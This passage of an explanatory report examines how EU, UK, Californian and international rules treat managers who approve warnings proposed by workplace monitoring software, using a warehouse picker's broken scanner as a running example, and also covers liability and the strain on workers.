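Reviewers have to meet the expectations in the draft for every decision about a person, so spot checks do not count. The previous section suggested thoroughly checking a random sample of warnings, but if a reviewer investigates 120 out of 1,000 and the other 880 go out unread, those 880 are solely automated, and the employer owes the safeguards to each employee who receives one. An employer can avoid this by issuing only the warnings it has investigated and dropping the other flags. The ICO does not count designing the software or choosing its thresholds as involvement, because that work happens long before any decision about a particular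 person.

One example in the draft closely resembles the warehouse case. A clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a certain number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement. Yet the manager reviews only the data that the system collected. If the employee was recorded as late because the clock at one entrance was wrong, the manager could review the records conscientiously without finding the mistake. An employer could cite this example to defend a manager who had read the picker's scan record with some care, but hardly one who took 40 seconds.

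The guidance has another gap for software that follows simple rules. In the ICO's view, a system takes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it merely applies a rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. *Key findings*, another chapter of the ICO's recruitment report, applies the same reasoning to yes-or-no screening questions, such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK. An employer could argue that "30 idle minutes means a written warning" is also a rule that a person set, so software that applies it does not take a decision.

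The argument is weaker for a flag based on the bottom 5%, since the software has to rank the picker against her colleagues. It can also be challenged for the 30-minute rule, because calling 40 minutes without a scan "idle" is a judgement about what the picker was doing, whereas the right to work is a fact about the applicant. The EU guidelines, by contrast, count even the use of a simple rule as an automated decision, as with speeding fines based purely on camera evidence. If the ICO's distinction survives, British employees could have fewer rights against a crude timer than against sophisticated software, although the timer is more likely to miss a broken scanner.

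The distinction may not survive in the final guidance. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the consultation closed on 29 May and that the regulator will withdraw its older guidance once it finishes the new version. The new guidance will also contribute to a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to prepare, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in October the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents to help it write the code, with replies due by 20 November. Until the ICO finishes the guidance and the code, employers have only the Act and the draft guidance to work from.

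### California's definition of human involvement

California has two sets of rules that define the reviewer's job differently. The first is the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisions, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision, reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

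This definition is the clearest because it treats the output and the other relevant information separately. A manager who studies just the flag meets only half of the second part, however long he takes. The picker's manager fails the second part, and probably the first as well if he reads "40 minutes idle" as a measurement of idleness. The employer would then have to tell employees about the technology in advance, give them access to information about how it affected them, and in some cases let them opt out.

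But the regulations apply only to a list of significant decisions. For employment, these are hiring, assigning work, setting pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. A written warning is not on the list, so the picker would have no rights under these rules when her manager approves the warning in 40 seconds. She would have them if the same software later led to her dismissal, but by then everyone may have forgotten the scanner.

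### SB 947

The other set of rules does cover warnings. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies from 1 July 2027. A year earlier he had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, because he thought its notification duties were unfocused and its restrictions too broad. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system for a disciplinary or termination decision. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision.

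If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relied primarily on software must also give the employee a separate written notice that discloses this, states that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, names a contact, and mentions that retaliation is illegal. On request, the employee can get a meaningful description of the data about her that the system used.

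#### From investigation to corroboration

Earlier versions of the bill demanded much more from the reviewer. The March 2026 version required the employer to order an "independent investigation" even when software had only assisted a decision (California Legislature, analysis of *SB 947*). By June the bill required an independent investigation only if the employer primarily relied on the software, but the reviewer still had to compile corroborating or supporting information, such as witness interviews, personnel files or the employee's work (Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment, *SB 947*, 2026).

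The enacted text drops the word "investigation". The reviewer may corroborate the decision with data "collected or used to produce" the output, or with other relevant information. The text still lists witness interviews and personnel files, but as an alternative to that data. The law therefore expressly permits a reviewer to reread only the data behind a flag.

The changes also reduced workers' other rights. The June version let workers ask for a copy of their last 12 months of data and counted independent contractors as workers. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that later versions replaced the copy with a description of the data and dropped deactivation, the usual way a platform dismisses somebody, from the notice rules. Workers also lost the right to bring their own lawsuits under the Act.

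The unions behind the bill had cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it make final decisions without human input. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) records business groups' reply that even small employers would face heavy compliance costs and litigation over any misstep. Investigating every flag independently would have been expensive, as the earlier figure of two full-time salaries for 1,000 warnings suggests. Corroboration from the system's own data is much cheaper because it requires no independent investigation, but it catches fewer errors for the same reason.

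#### The 40-second approval under SB 947

The employer would first argue that the software falls outside the law. SB 947 covers processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issue a score, classification or recommendation, but excludes calculators and databases. A lawyer could argue that a timer with a 30-minute limit is a calculator. According to National Law Review, productivity scores and attendance analytics could be covered, and the bottom 5% flag seems clearly covered.

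The employer would find it harder to dispute that it relied "primarily" on the software here, since the manager used nothing else. The Act does not define the word, and National Law Review predicts litigation over it. An employer could try to avoid the duty by adding a line to each warning about the employee's general attitude and calling the software one factor among several. But once somebody has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the rules. This is better for the picker than a rule that would require her to find out how her manager had spent 40 seconds.

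The remaining question is whether he corroborated the warning. If he looked only at the proposal before clicking, he did not, and the employer has broken the law. If he opened the scan record, saw no scans between 14:10 and 14:50 and approved the warning, the employer could say that he used the data behind the output, as the Act allows. He could do this in 40 seconds. A court might reply that corroborating something normally means supporting it with other evidence, but the words "collected or used to produce" make that reading difficult.

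The penalty is $500 per violation. If a manager cost the employer $40 an hour, for example, a 20-minute check would cost about $13, and the penalty would equal the cost of about 38 checks. An employer that expected the authorities to punish fewer than one in 38 unchecked warnings would then save money by skipping the checks. This calculation leaves out the punitive damages and legal fees that a court can add. National Law Review also expects some employees to try to enforce the Act through another California statute that lets them sue over breaches of the Labor Code. The Act may not cover unionised warehouses whose collective agreement explicitly waives it and provides protection from algorithmic management.

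### A careful reading of the wrong evidence

All four tests were written with careless approvals in mind, and most of them don't count such an approval as a human decision. They differ much more over a manager who reads something before approving. Suppose a second manager spends ten minutes on the picker's flag. He opens the scan record, confirms the gap, checks that the name and shift are right, and approves the warning without speaking to the picker. A third manager asks her what happened and finds the fault log.

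| The manager's review | EU, Article 22 | UK, Act and draft guidance | California privacy regulations, if she is dismissed | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds, reads only the flag | Solely automated | Solely automated, if a timer's output counts as a decision | No human involvement | Unlawful, unless a look at the scan record counts as corroboration |
| Ten minutes, reads only the system's data | Probably solely automated, because he ignored relevant data | Probably a human decision, judging by the attendance example | Probably no human involvement | Probably lawful |
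| Asks the picker and checks the fault log | Human decision | Human decision | Human involvement | Lawful |

The answers for the second manager are predictions, because no court has ruled on facts like these. His case is the most instructive of the three because he worked conscientiously and still approved a wrong warning. He would have approved it even after an hour with the scan record, because the record is accurate but doesn't contain the missing fact. The participants in the Zurich experiment were in the same position.

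A reviewer who reads the system's own data can still find errors in how the software handled it, such as a warning linked to the wrong employee, a shift counted twice or a total that does not match the scans behind it. California's law will probably reduce such errors, but it will do much less about warnings that are wrong because of something the software never recorded.

In San Bernardino, the picker would receive a notice that a human had corroborated the software's output. The notice would also name someone she could tell about her scanner, but SB 947 gives her no right to have the warning reconsidered. A picker in Coventry would have that right if her employer had admitted that the software decided, but not if the second manager's ten minutes counted as a human decision.

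## Who answers for an approved decision

Suppose the picker with the broken scanner complains, and her employer accepts that the warning was wrong. The vendor, the head-office team that set the 30-minute limit and the manager each left the checking to somebody else, so each can now blame another, and human resources can say that the template looked complete. In the OECD's survey, 28% of the managers reported unclear accountability for wrong decisions.

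### Who could have prevented the wrong warning

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should put the cost of a harm on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This principle helps to divide responsibility here, though it does not settle who is morally to blame. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 proposed warnings are wrong, and 60 of those would disappear if the software checked the scanner, conveyor and maintenance logs. The vendor or the head-office team could add that check once, whereas the manager would have to investigate every warning by hand to find the same errors. The other 40 include cases that no log records, such as the flat battery, and the manager can find those most easily by asking the employee.

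| Who | What they decided | What they could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's engineers | A gap between scans counts as idle time | That scanners fail, though not that hers failed that day |
| The head-office team | 30 idle minutes lead to a proposed warning | How many earlier warnings followed equipment faults |
| The manager | This warning should go ahead | What happened to her scanner |
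| Human resources | His template was good enough | Whether he had checked anything besides the idle time |

The head-office team influenced every warning in the warehouse, yet its members are the hardest to hold to account. The software logs who clicked "approve" and when, but it may not log who chose 30 minutes instead of 45, or why. The team may have just kept the vendor's default. To trace responsibility for its warnings, an employer would have to record each change to a threshold as carefully as each approval, with a name, a date and a reason.

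### The moral crumple zone

If the log contains only the manager's name, the manager is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, a person instead takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it.

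One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that public accounts of such accidents focus on the last people to touch the controls and neglect how designers had divided the work between them and the machine.

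The manager's screen resembles that light. It shows that the scans stopped, and he takes it to mean that the picker did.

The manager is a moral crumple zone only if he had little control over the warning and others blame him as though he had a lot. He often has little control, but others blame him this way less often than the metaphor suggests, because wrong warnings seldom come to light. The picker may well blame him, since he hands her the warning, but his own superiors have no reason to. So on an ordinary day the recommendation protects the manager, as described earlier, and the picker bears the harm.

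The manager's position changes when a mistake becomes expensive or public, for example because a dismissed employee sues. The company then benefits from a record that somebody reviewed the case. Suppose its policy tells him to investigate every warning thoroughly, but it gives him time for only 120 out of 1,000, as in the earlier example. He will break the policy in the other 880 cases however hard he works, and the company can cite the breach whenever one of them goes wrong. This closely resembles what Elish describes.

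Some approving managers do deserve blame, such as one who had a quiet afternoon and didn't ask the picker, who was ten metres away. An investigator can judge whether a manager is to blame by asking whether a careful person in the same job, with the same screen and queue, would have caught the error. If not, the investigator should look at whoever designed the job. The manager with 880 impossible reviews still has one duty, which is to tell his superiors that he isn't doing them. Whether he dares to depends on how the company treats people who report such things.

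### What the employer owes and what the manager still risks

Employment law already largely solves this problem, because the employer is normally liable for what its managers do at work. An employee who claims unfair dismissal sues the company and does not have to prove which person in the chain made the mistake. In the United States, federal appeals courts have generally held that supervisors are not personally liable under the main law against job discrimination. Holding the company liable also makes sense in Calabresi's terms, since it chose the software, the threshold and the manager's workload, and can change them.

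But the court decides only who pays the employee. Inside the company, the manager can still lose his bonus, his promotion or his job for failing to follow the review procedure. He may have to testify about what he looked at in a case he does not remember. His employer can blame him for the error even while it compensates the employee.

In some countries the manager can also be personally liable. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employee who discriminates against a colleague in the course of his work can be liable alongside the employer. The employer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination, but the manager can be liable even if that defence succeeds. The manager has a defence if he reasonably relied on the employer's statement that his act was lawful.

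Suppose software counts longer bathroom breaks as idle time, and so proposes more warnings for people with certain disabilities. The manager approves the warnings one by one without seeing the pattern. To argue that the company took all reasonable steps, its lawyers produce his training certificate and a notice that told him he was responsible for each decision. This defence is unlikely to succeed, because the company also chose the software and tribunals rarely accept the argument. In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, such a notice had no significant effect on checking, so the notice's main use to the company could be as evidence against its own manager.

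### Whether the vendor answers too

The leading case on vendors is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and received only rejections. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that one rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no person had read his application. The hour is weak evidence, since a recruiter could have rejected him in the afternoon and the software could have sent the notice that night. He also describes rejections within minutes of applying, which are harder to explain that way.

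In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. Workday replied that it supplies software and does not make hiring decisions. American discrimination laws cover employers and their agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday might have acted as the employers' agent. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim that it had discriminated on purpose, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The remaining claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

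In another order, on 22 June 2026, Lin largely refused to dismiss the amended complaint, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She let the plaintiffs argue that the software harms disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, and dismissed only a claim about Asian American applicants, on procedural grounds. Claims under California's discrimination law also survived, although many of the plaintiffs live and applied for jobs elsewhere. Lawyers at Duane Morris explain in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran the screening tools from its Californian headquarters. If that reasoning survives, a vendor based in California could be liable under that state's law for rejections in Texas.

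The June order did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminate, because at this stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look at qualifications, not protected traits.

Workday's main defence is that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", as a spokesperson told ITPro. That is a fair description if recruiters read every application and treat the ranking as one opinion. But the ICO found employers whose managers often ignored the answers of low-scoring candidates, and in such a firm the ranking determines who has no chance. The defence therefore depends on reviews that the vendor does not carry out and may never have checked. A vendor that wanted to rely on this defence could measure how often its customers advance candidates whom its software ranked low.

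The picker could not use Mobley's theory, because a broken scanner is not discrimination. A disabled colleague whose longer breaks the software counts as idle time might have a better chance, if the employer bought the system from a vendor. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would not help the picker either. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, but it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so she would have no claim for losing her job over a wrong warning if she suffered no medical harm. Her employer could try to recover its costs from the vendor, if their contract allows that.

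### Who must provide oversight under the AI Act

Liability applies after harm has occurred, while the EU's AI Act requires companies to arrange oversight in advance. The Act divides this work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. An employer that develops a system for its own warehouses is both. The Act treats the use of AI in hiring, promotion, dismissal, and the monitoring and evaluation of employees as high-risk. The duties for these uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027.

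Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people who oversee it can understand what it can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Providers and employers that breach these duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The manager does not face these fines, so the Act itself does not make him take the blame for the system's failures.

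Article 14 covers the meaning of the output and the places where the system errs, but not understanding of the employee's case, which control also requires. A manager who had everything the article lists could still approve the picker's warning because he had no time to ask her. The word "support" in Article 26 is the best basis for an argument about time. An inspector could reasonably say that 40 hours for 1,000 warnings is not support, but the Act gives no figure.

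The provision on automation bias also requires less than it seems to. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and an on-screen notice might satisfy that requirement. But the warning Kupfer and colleagues tested did not measurably improve people's choices. Neither article sets a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors.

Employers also have fewer duties than providers. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Pape reads the Act as requiring employers only to inform workers before using a high-risk system and to ensure human oversight. The Act covers only AI, and its definition of AI excludes software that just carries out rules written by people. The 30-minute timer probably falls outside that definition. An employer would argue that the bottom 5% flag does too, since sorting people by a rate is simple arithmetic.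 The warnings described in this reference could therefore continue unchanged after December 2027.

### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive has stricter rules for a smaller group of workers. It covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, whether or not the software counts as AI. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. The platform must explain decisions that software made or supported, and give written reasons for the most serious ones. The worker can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her.

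Overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. In the earlier model of a manager's incentives, this lowers *k*, what the manager loses by overriding the software. It doesn't shorten the time a check takes or increase what the overseer gains by catching an error, so an overloaded reviewer who is safe from retaliation could still approve everything. Protection is also hard to enforce when the penalty is subtle, because a reviewer would struggle to prove that she missed a promotion because of her overrides.

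The directive does not say how much thought a person must give a decision for it to count as human, so approval by a platform employee who confirms 500 deactivations in a morning might qualify. The Amsterdam court's ruling on Uber's reviewers suggests that judges would check whether the employee had actually considered each case. Workers can also require the platform to review a decision, which may protect them better than court scrutiny.

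Few workers can rely on any of this yet, because a directive generally does not bind private companies until a country has written it into national law. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had conceded that the country would be late. The Commission can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting for the EU to weaken the rules, and notes that employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of them. In Greece, a parliamentary committee began to discuss a bill on 25 November, according to Flash.gr's *Εργασιακό νομοσχέδιο*. Under the bill, a food courier could not lose his account over low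 ratings alone, because a person would have to make that decision.

Warehouse workers are outside the directive, even if their employer uses the same kind of software.

### The ILO's platform convention

The same boundary limits a new treaty, Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy, from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. Delegates of governments, employers and workers adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The ILO's question-and-answer page *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* describes it as the first international labour standard devoted to platform work. The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, according to National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026).

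Its Articles 13 to 15 focus on what happens when a worker objects to a decision, whereas the directive requires a person to be involved before the most serious decisions are made. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* describes the sequence in these articles. Platforms must inform workers about the systems that monitor them or generate decisions about them. When such a system generates a decision with serious adverse effects, the worker can ask for a written explanation. For non-payment, suspension, deactivation or termination, the worker can also ask for a review, and platforms must ensure "appropriate human involvement" in it, as OnLabor quotes the text.

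Because workers must request this review, it helps only those who are not afraid to complain. Its value also depends on how a country interprets "appropriate". The country could require a reviewer who hears the worker and can reverse the outcome, or accept one who only confirms that the data match. *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, says negotiators contested these provisions very heavily.

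The convention binds only countries that ratify it. It needs two ratifications to take effect, and then applies to each country twelve months after that country ratifies, according to The Straits Times' *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation*. The American delegate urged "extreme caution" about binding rules in fast-changing parts of the economy.

Wolters Kluwer's article argues that the convention could still serve as a benchmark for ordinary workplaces. A worker needs an explanation and a review because a system has shaped a decision about her livelihood in a way she can't see, and this can happen in a warehouse as easily as on an app. The article sensibly adds that ordinary employees may already have ways to appeal, such as a grievance procedure or a labour court, so these rights need not take the same form for them.

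### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Parliament wants to extend such rights to every worker in the EU. On 17 December 2025 it adopted a resolution asking the Commission for a law on algorithmic management, by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. Under the resolution, human oversight "must not be merely a formalistic exercise", and the overseer must be genuinely able to understand the system, monitor it and intervene. The Parliament also wants humans to always make the decisions on hiring, dismissal, pay changes and discipline, and workers to be able to get an explanation and a review.

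Parliament's wording closes the gap in Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers decisions that software takes or substantially supports, so an employer could not avoid giving an explanation by having a manager approve the result. It also covers warnings. The picker would have a right to reasons and a review even if her manager had spent only 40 seconds on her case.

Requiring a person to take every such decision could backfire, however. Suppose a shop's software recalculates commissions for 80 employees each month. If every change in pay needs a human decision, the manager has 80 more items to approve, most of them arithmetic. He would probably approve them all at once, and might start handling the dismissals and warnings in the same queue that way too. Parliament's text includes requirements for competence, training and authority, but none for enough time to review each decision.

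The European Commission plans to respond with a Quality Jobs Act. In July 2026 it opened a second consultation with unions and employers, which ran until 28 September, and promised a proposal later that year (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). Infobae's *Bruselas consulta a sindicatos y patronales sobre la futura Ley de Empleo* (2026) reports that the measures under study included rules to ensure human supervision of automated decisions and to prevent excessive monitoring. That summer, the Commission had not decided whether to give workers an explicit right to contest an algorithm's decision, according to Money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii*, or whether to propose one directive or several, according to Angene's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (2026).

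As of 5 December 2026 the proposal has not been published, so nobody outside the Commission can say what it will require of a manager who approves a warning. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge, hoped to have it adopted early in the month, and Castania, in *In Europa serve un lavoro di qualità*, also expects it in December. Even once proposed, it would not help anybody soon. The Platform Work Directive's deadline for national laws came five years after the Commission proposed it in December 2021. At that pace, a warehouse worker would wait until the end of 2031 for the new rules.

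#### What unions and employers want

Pape reports that the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants binding rules based on the principle that a human stays in control. After Parliament's vote, the ETUC said in a statement published by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, that unions were already seeing unfair automated dismissals and opaque decisions. The statement does not include the number of such dismissals.

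Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* argues that employers should remain responsible for software they buy, that vendors should also answer for flawed systems, and that workers should have a right to independent human review. It also calls for unions to bargain over the design of these systems, because an employer can otherwise set targets and disciplinary rules by choosing a product. Of these measures, only bargaining addresses the rules themselves. A reviewer can cancel one picker's warning, but a union could negotiate the 30-minute limit, and would have to be told who set it. Workers without a union would need another route, such as the joint committees the article proposes.

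BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warns against excessive regulation that would harm competitiveness and against measures that could undermine negotiation between employers and unions. According to Pape, it also considers job quality in Europe generally good, and much higher than elsewhere. Parliament's resolution partly supports the employers' case by citing a finding that 64% of small and medium-sized firms regard regulation and paperwork as their biggest problem. Three EU laws already touch on the subject, and a shop with 80 employees has no compliance department to work out how they fit together.

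Not all employers oppose new rules. According to Otto's *Pracodawcy ostrzegają przed rewolucją w podwykonawstwie*, Robert Lisicki of the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan called the Commission's account of AI and algorithmic management balanced and was more worried about its plans for subcontracting. In a Eurobarometer survey of small and mid-sized firms cited by Social Europe, 42% already used AI or algorithmic management, and 49% did not trust such systems with decisions about their workforce. Presumably some firms that use the software also distrust it, which gives them their own reason to want better review.

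The two sides disagree mainly about who should pay for checking. A right to review costs an employer little if few people use it or if the employer's first decisions are usually right, while a duty to investigate every warning takes the same staff time whatever the error rate. An employer that objects to the duty to investigate has a weaker case against the right to review.

### The reasons an employee is owed

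Several of these laws entitle an employee to an explanation, but not all require the same one. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that a person in this position is entitled to an explanation she can understand of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have led to a different result may be. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to an authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against hers.

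This right comes from the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, so an employer could argue that it disappears when a manager has reviewed the case properly. Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when a manager has reviewed and approved the decision. If an employer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the employee considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She may not have this right under Article 86 if the system falls outside the Act's definition of AI, as the 30-minute timer may.

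The explanation suggested by the Court would accurately tell the picker that she would not have received a warning with 29 idle minutes instead of 40. That explains what the software did, but she needs to know whether the manager would still have approved the warning if he had known that her scanner was broken. The software has no data on scanners, so its output cannot show this. Only the manager could tell her, and he never considered it. Because his decision did not depend on the reasons for the warning, his approval was an empty review and he has no reasons to give her.

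A manager who does not understand the output may do more harm by explaining it than by saying nothing. If he mistakes a worker's place in the bottom 5% for a measure of effort, he will tell her that she did not work hard enough, and she may waste her appeal proving that she did. A manager who understands the output would tell her that her rate was lower than that of 95% of her colleagues and that it was calculated over the whole shift. She could reply at once that she had no working scanner for 40 minutes of it.

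According to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), a Finnish report on algorithmic management, in the worst cases even the employee's supervisor cannot explain the grounds for a decision. An employer could reply that the supervisor does not have to, because the duty to explain falls on the company, which can ask its engineers or the vendor. Engineers can describe the data, the formula and the threshold better than any area manager, which covers the first half of Article 86, the role of the system, but they cannot supply the main elements of a decision they did not take. If the manager cannot supply them either, someone in human resources has to invent them afterwards.

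To explain the warning honestly, the employer would have to tell the picker that the software proposed it and that her manager approved it after 40 seconds without further enquiries. Few employers would want to put that in a letter, so they have a reason either to review warnings properly or to write vaguer explanations. The picker can find out which her employer did by asking what her manager checked besides the scan record.

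## What unchecked approval does to employees

If the manager checked only the scan record, the picker has a warning she did not deserve. It may have no further effect, or she may eventually lose her job, depending on what her employer does with it.

Studies of algorithmic management often find stressed and exhausted employees. Working under the software, with its timers, targets and constant recording, can harm them even when a manager reviews its recommendations carefully. Unchecked approval can add a second harm, because nobody corrects the software's mistakes. A picker whose scanner has never failed has never had a wrong warning, but she puts off going to the bathroom because she knows a timer is running. A manager who examined every recommendation could not help her, since every recommendation about her is right. A picker with a broken scanner worries about the same timer and also has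 a warning that a careful manager would have stopped.

Most surveys compare employees who work under algorithmic management software with employees who do not, so they measure the harm from the software together with the harm from managers not correcting it. To isolate the harm from missing correction, researchers would have to compare employees under the same software whose managers correct it with those whose managers don't.

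### The strain of working under software

The most detailed European figures come from Eurofound's October 2026 report on job strain, which occurs when a job's demands exceed its resources, such as autonomy and support. Employees whose hours, tasks or performance are managed by software report higher demands of almost every kind, with the largest gaps in workload, time pressure and emotional demands. They also report more strain, especially under automatic scheduling and performance monitoring.

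Monitoring seems to make a strained job worse. Eurofound found that employees with both job strain and monitoring report slightly more exhaustion and work-family conflict than the separate effects of the two would predict when added together. For automatic scheduling, it found a slight effect in the opposite direction, on the edge of statistical significance.

Another survey, covering all 27 EU countries, had similar results. In a paper for the Joint Research Centre, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that employees under algorithmic management have less autonomy, have more trouble taking breaks and report more stress. Software that dictates how to do a task and how fast was most strongly linked to less discretion and harder work, and results tended to be worse where several tools were used together than where only one was.

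These surveys cannot show that the software caused the strain. Employers may install monitoring in jobs that were already hectic, and exhausted employees may be more aware of it. Both surveys group employees by what the software does, so they also don't show how much a better review would reduce the strain.

The country people work in seems to matter a great deal. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found the harmful associations almost entirely in Central and Eastern Europe, while job quality in western EU countries was generally neither better nor worse. They credit labour market institutions for the difference. Strong unions and works councils, which are elected bodies that represent a company's employees, give people somebody to complain to, which is one way to get an error corrected. But they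 also bargain over pace and staffing, and the countries differ in their industries and wages, so the comparison doesn't show which of these protects people.

In *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 telecoms call-centre workers in Britain and Greece, who blamed managers and business models more than the software for the harms. A company that wants more calls per hour can set a punishing target with or without AI, and a manager who reviews scores carefully still has to enforce the target.

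### How an uncorrected error spreads

Some employees need a person to correct the record every day. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is a two-year study of Amazon warehouse workers that drew on three online communities and interviews with 16 people from 16 sites in 12 American states. The workers distinguished direct jobs such as picking, in which scans record the work, from indirect jobs such as clearing empty containers, which leave no scans. One interviewee trains other workers, which looks like idle time in the computer system, so she has to type in a code to explain it. Another learned that managers entered her hours by hand when she moved to an indirect job. If either entry is missing, the hours worked look like time off task.

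Employees can notice a missing entry only if they know it should be there. Some interviewees learned by accident that the system tracked them, for example when a manager told them their rate in their first week. The study shows how such errors arise but not how often, since the interviewees were volunteers from online forums and none was a manager. Many others refused to talk, and some suspected the researcher of working for Amazon.

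A warning based on such an error stays in the employee's record and makes her explanation less believable the next time a scanner breaks. Other software may also use the record. If an employer ranks people for popular shifts by their disciplinary history, a picker can lose her Saturdays off because of a broken scanner. If a vendor trains a new system on past warnings, that system learns to treat the approved errors as correct.

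The errors matter most when they add up. Suppose scanners often lose their connection in one aisle, and as a result the software proposes at most one undeserved warning a month for a picker who works there. The chance of such a warning in any month is one in five. Under the Staten Island rule that Reuters described, six write-ups in a year lead to dismissal. The table gives the chance that she reaches six within 12 months because of such errors.

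| Her record | Manager approves everything | Manager catches half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| No deserved warnings | 1.9% | 0.05% |
| Three deserved warnings | 44% | 11% |

Even a mediocre review that catches half of the errors protects a picker with a clean record well. It cuts her risk of losing her job by a factor of about 36, because six separate errors have to go uncaught before she is dismissed. A colleague with three deserved warnings can be dismissed after only three uncaught errors, so under the same review she still has a one-in-nine chance of losing her job because of equipment faults.

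The right-hand column holds only if the manager has an independent chance of catching each error. If he does not know about the bad connection in that aisle, he will probably miss the fault every time, and her risk will stay close to the risk in the left-hand column. He could reduce it by asking about the earlier warnings before he approves the sixth.

An employee who expects nobody to listen to her explanations can try to avoid needing them by walking faster or skipping a break. If her employer bases its target on what most workers achieve, as in the Amazon documents from Canada, her extra speed helps raise the target for everyone. Cheon and Erickson found that workers used "tricks" to keep up their rates, mostly in ways that served management's interest in high output. Eurofound's literature review casts doubt on whether such tactics can last outside platform work. In *Implications of algorithmic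 management for work, employment and social dialogue* (2025), Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk argue that direct supervision in ordinary workplaces makes resistance easier to see and punish. Tricks that raise output may survive because supervisors have no reason to stop them.

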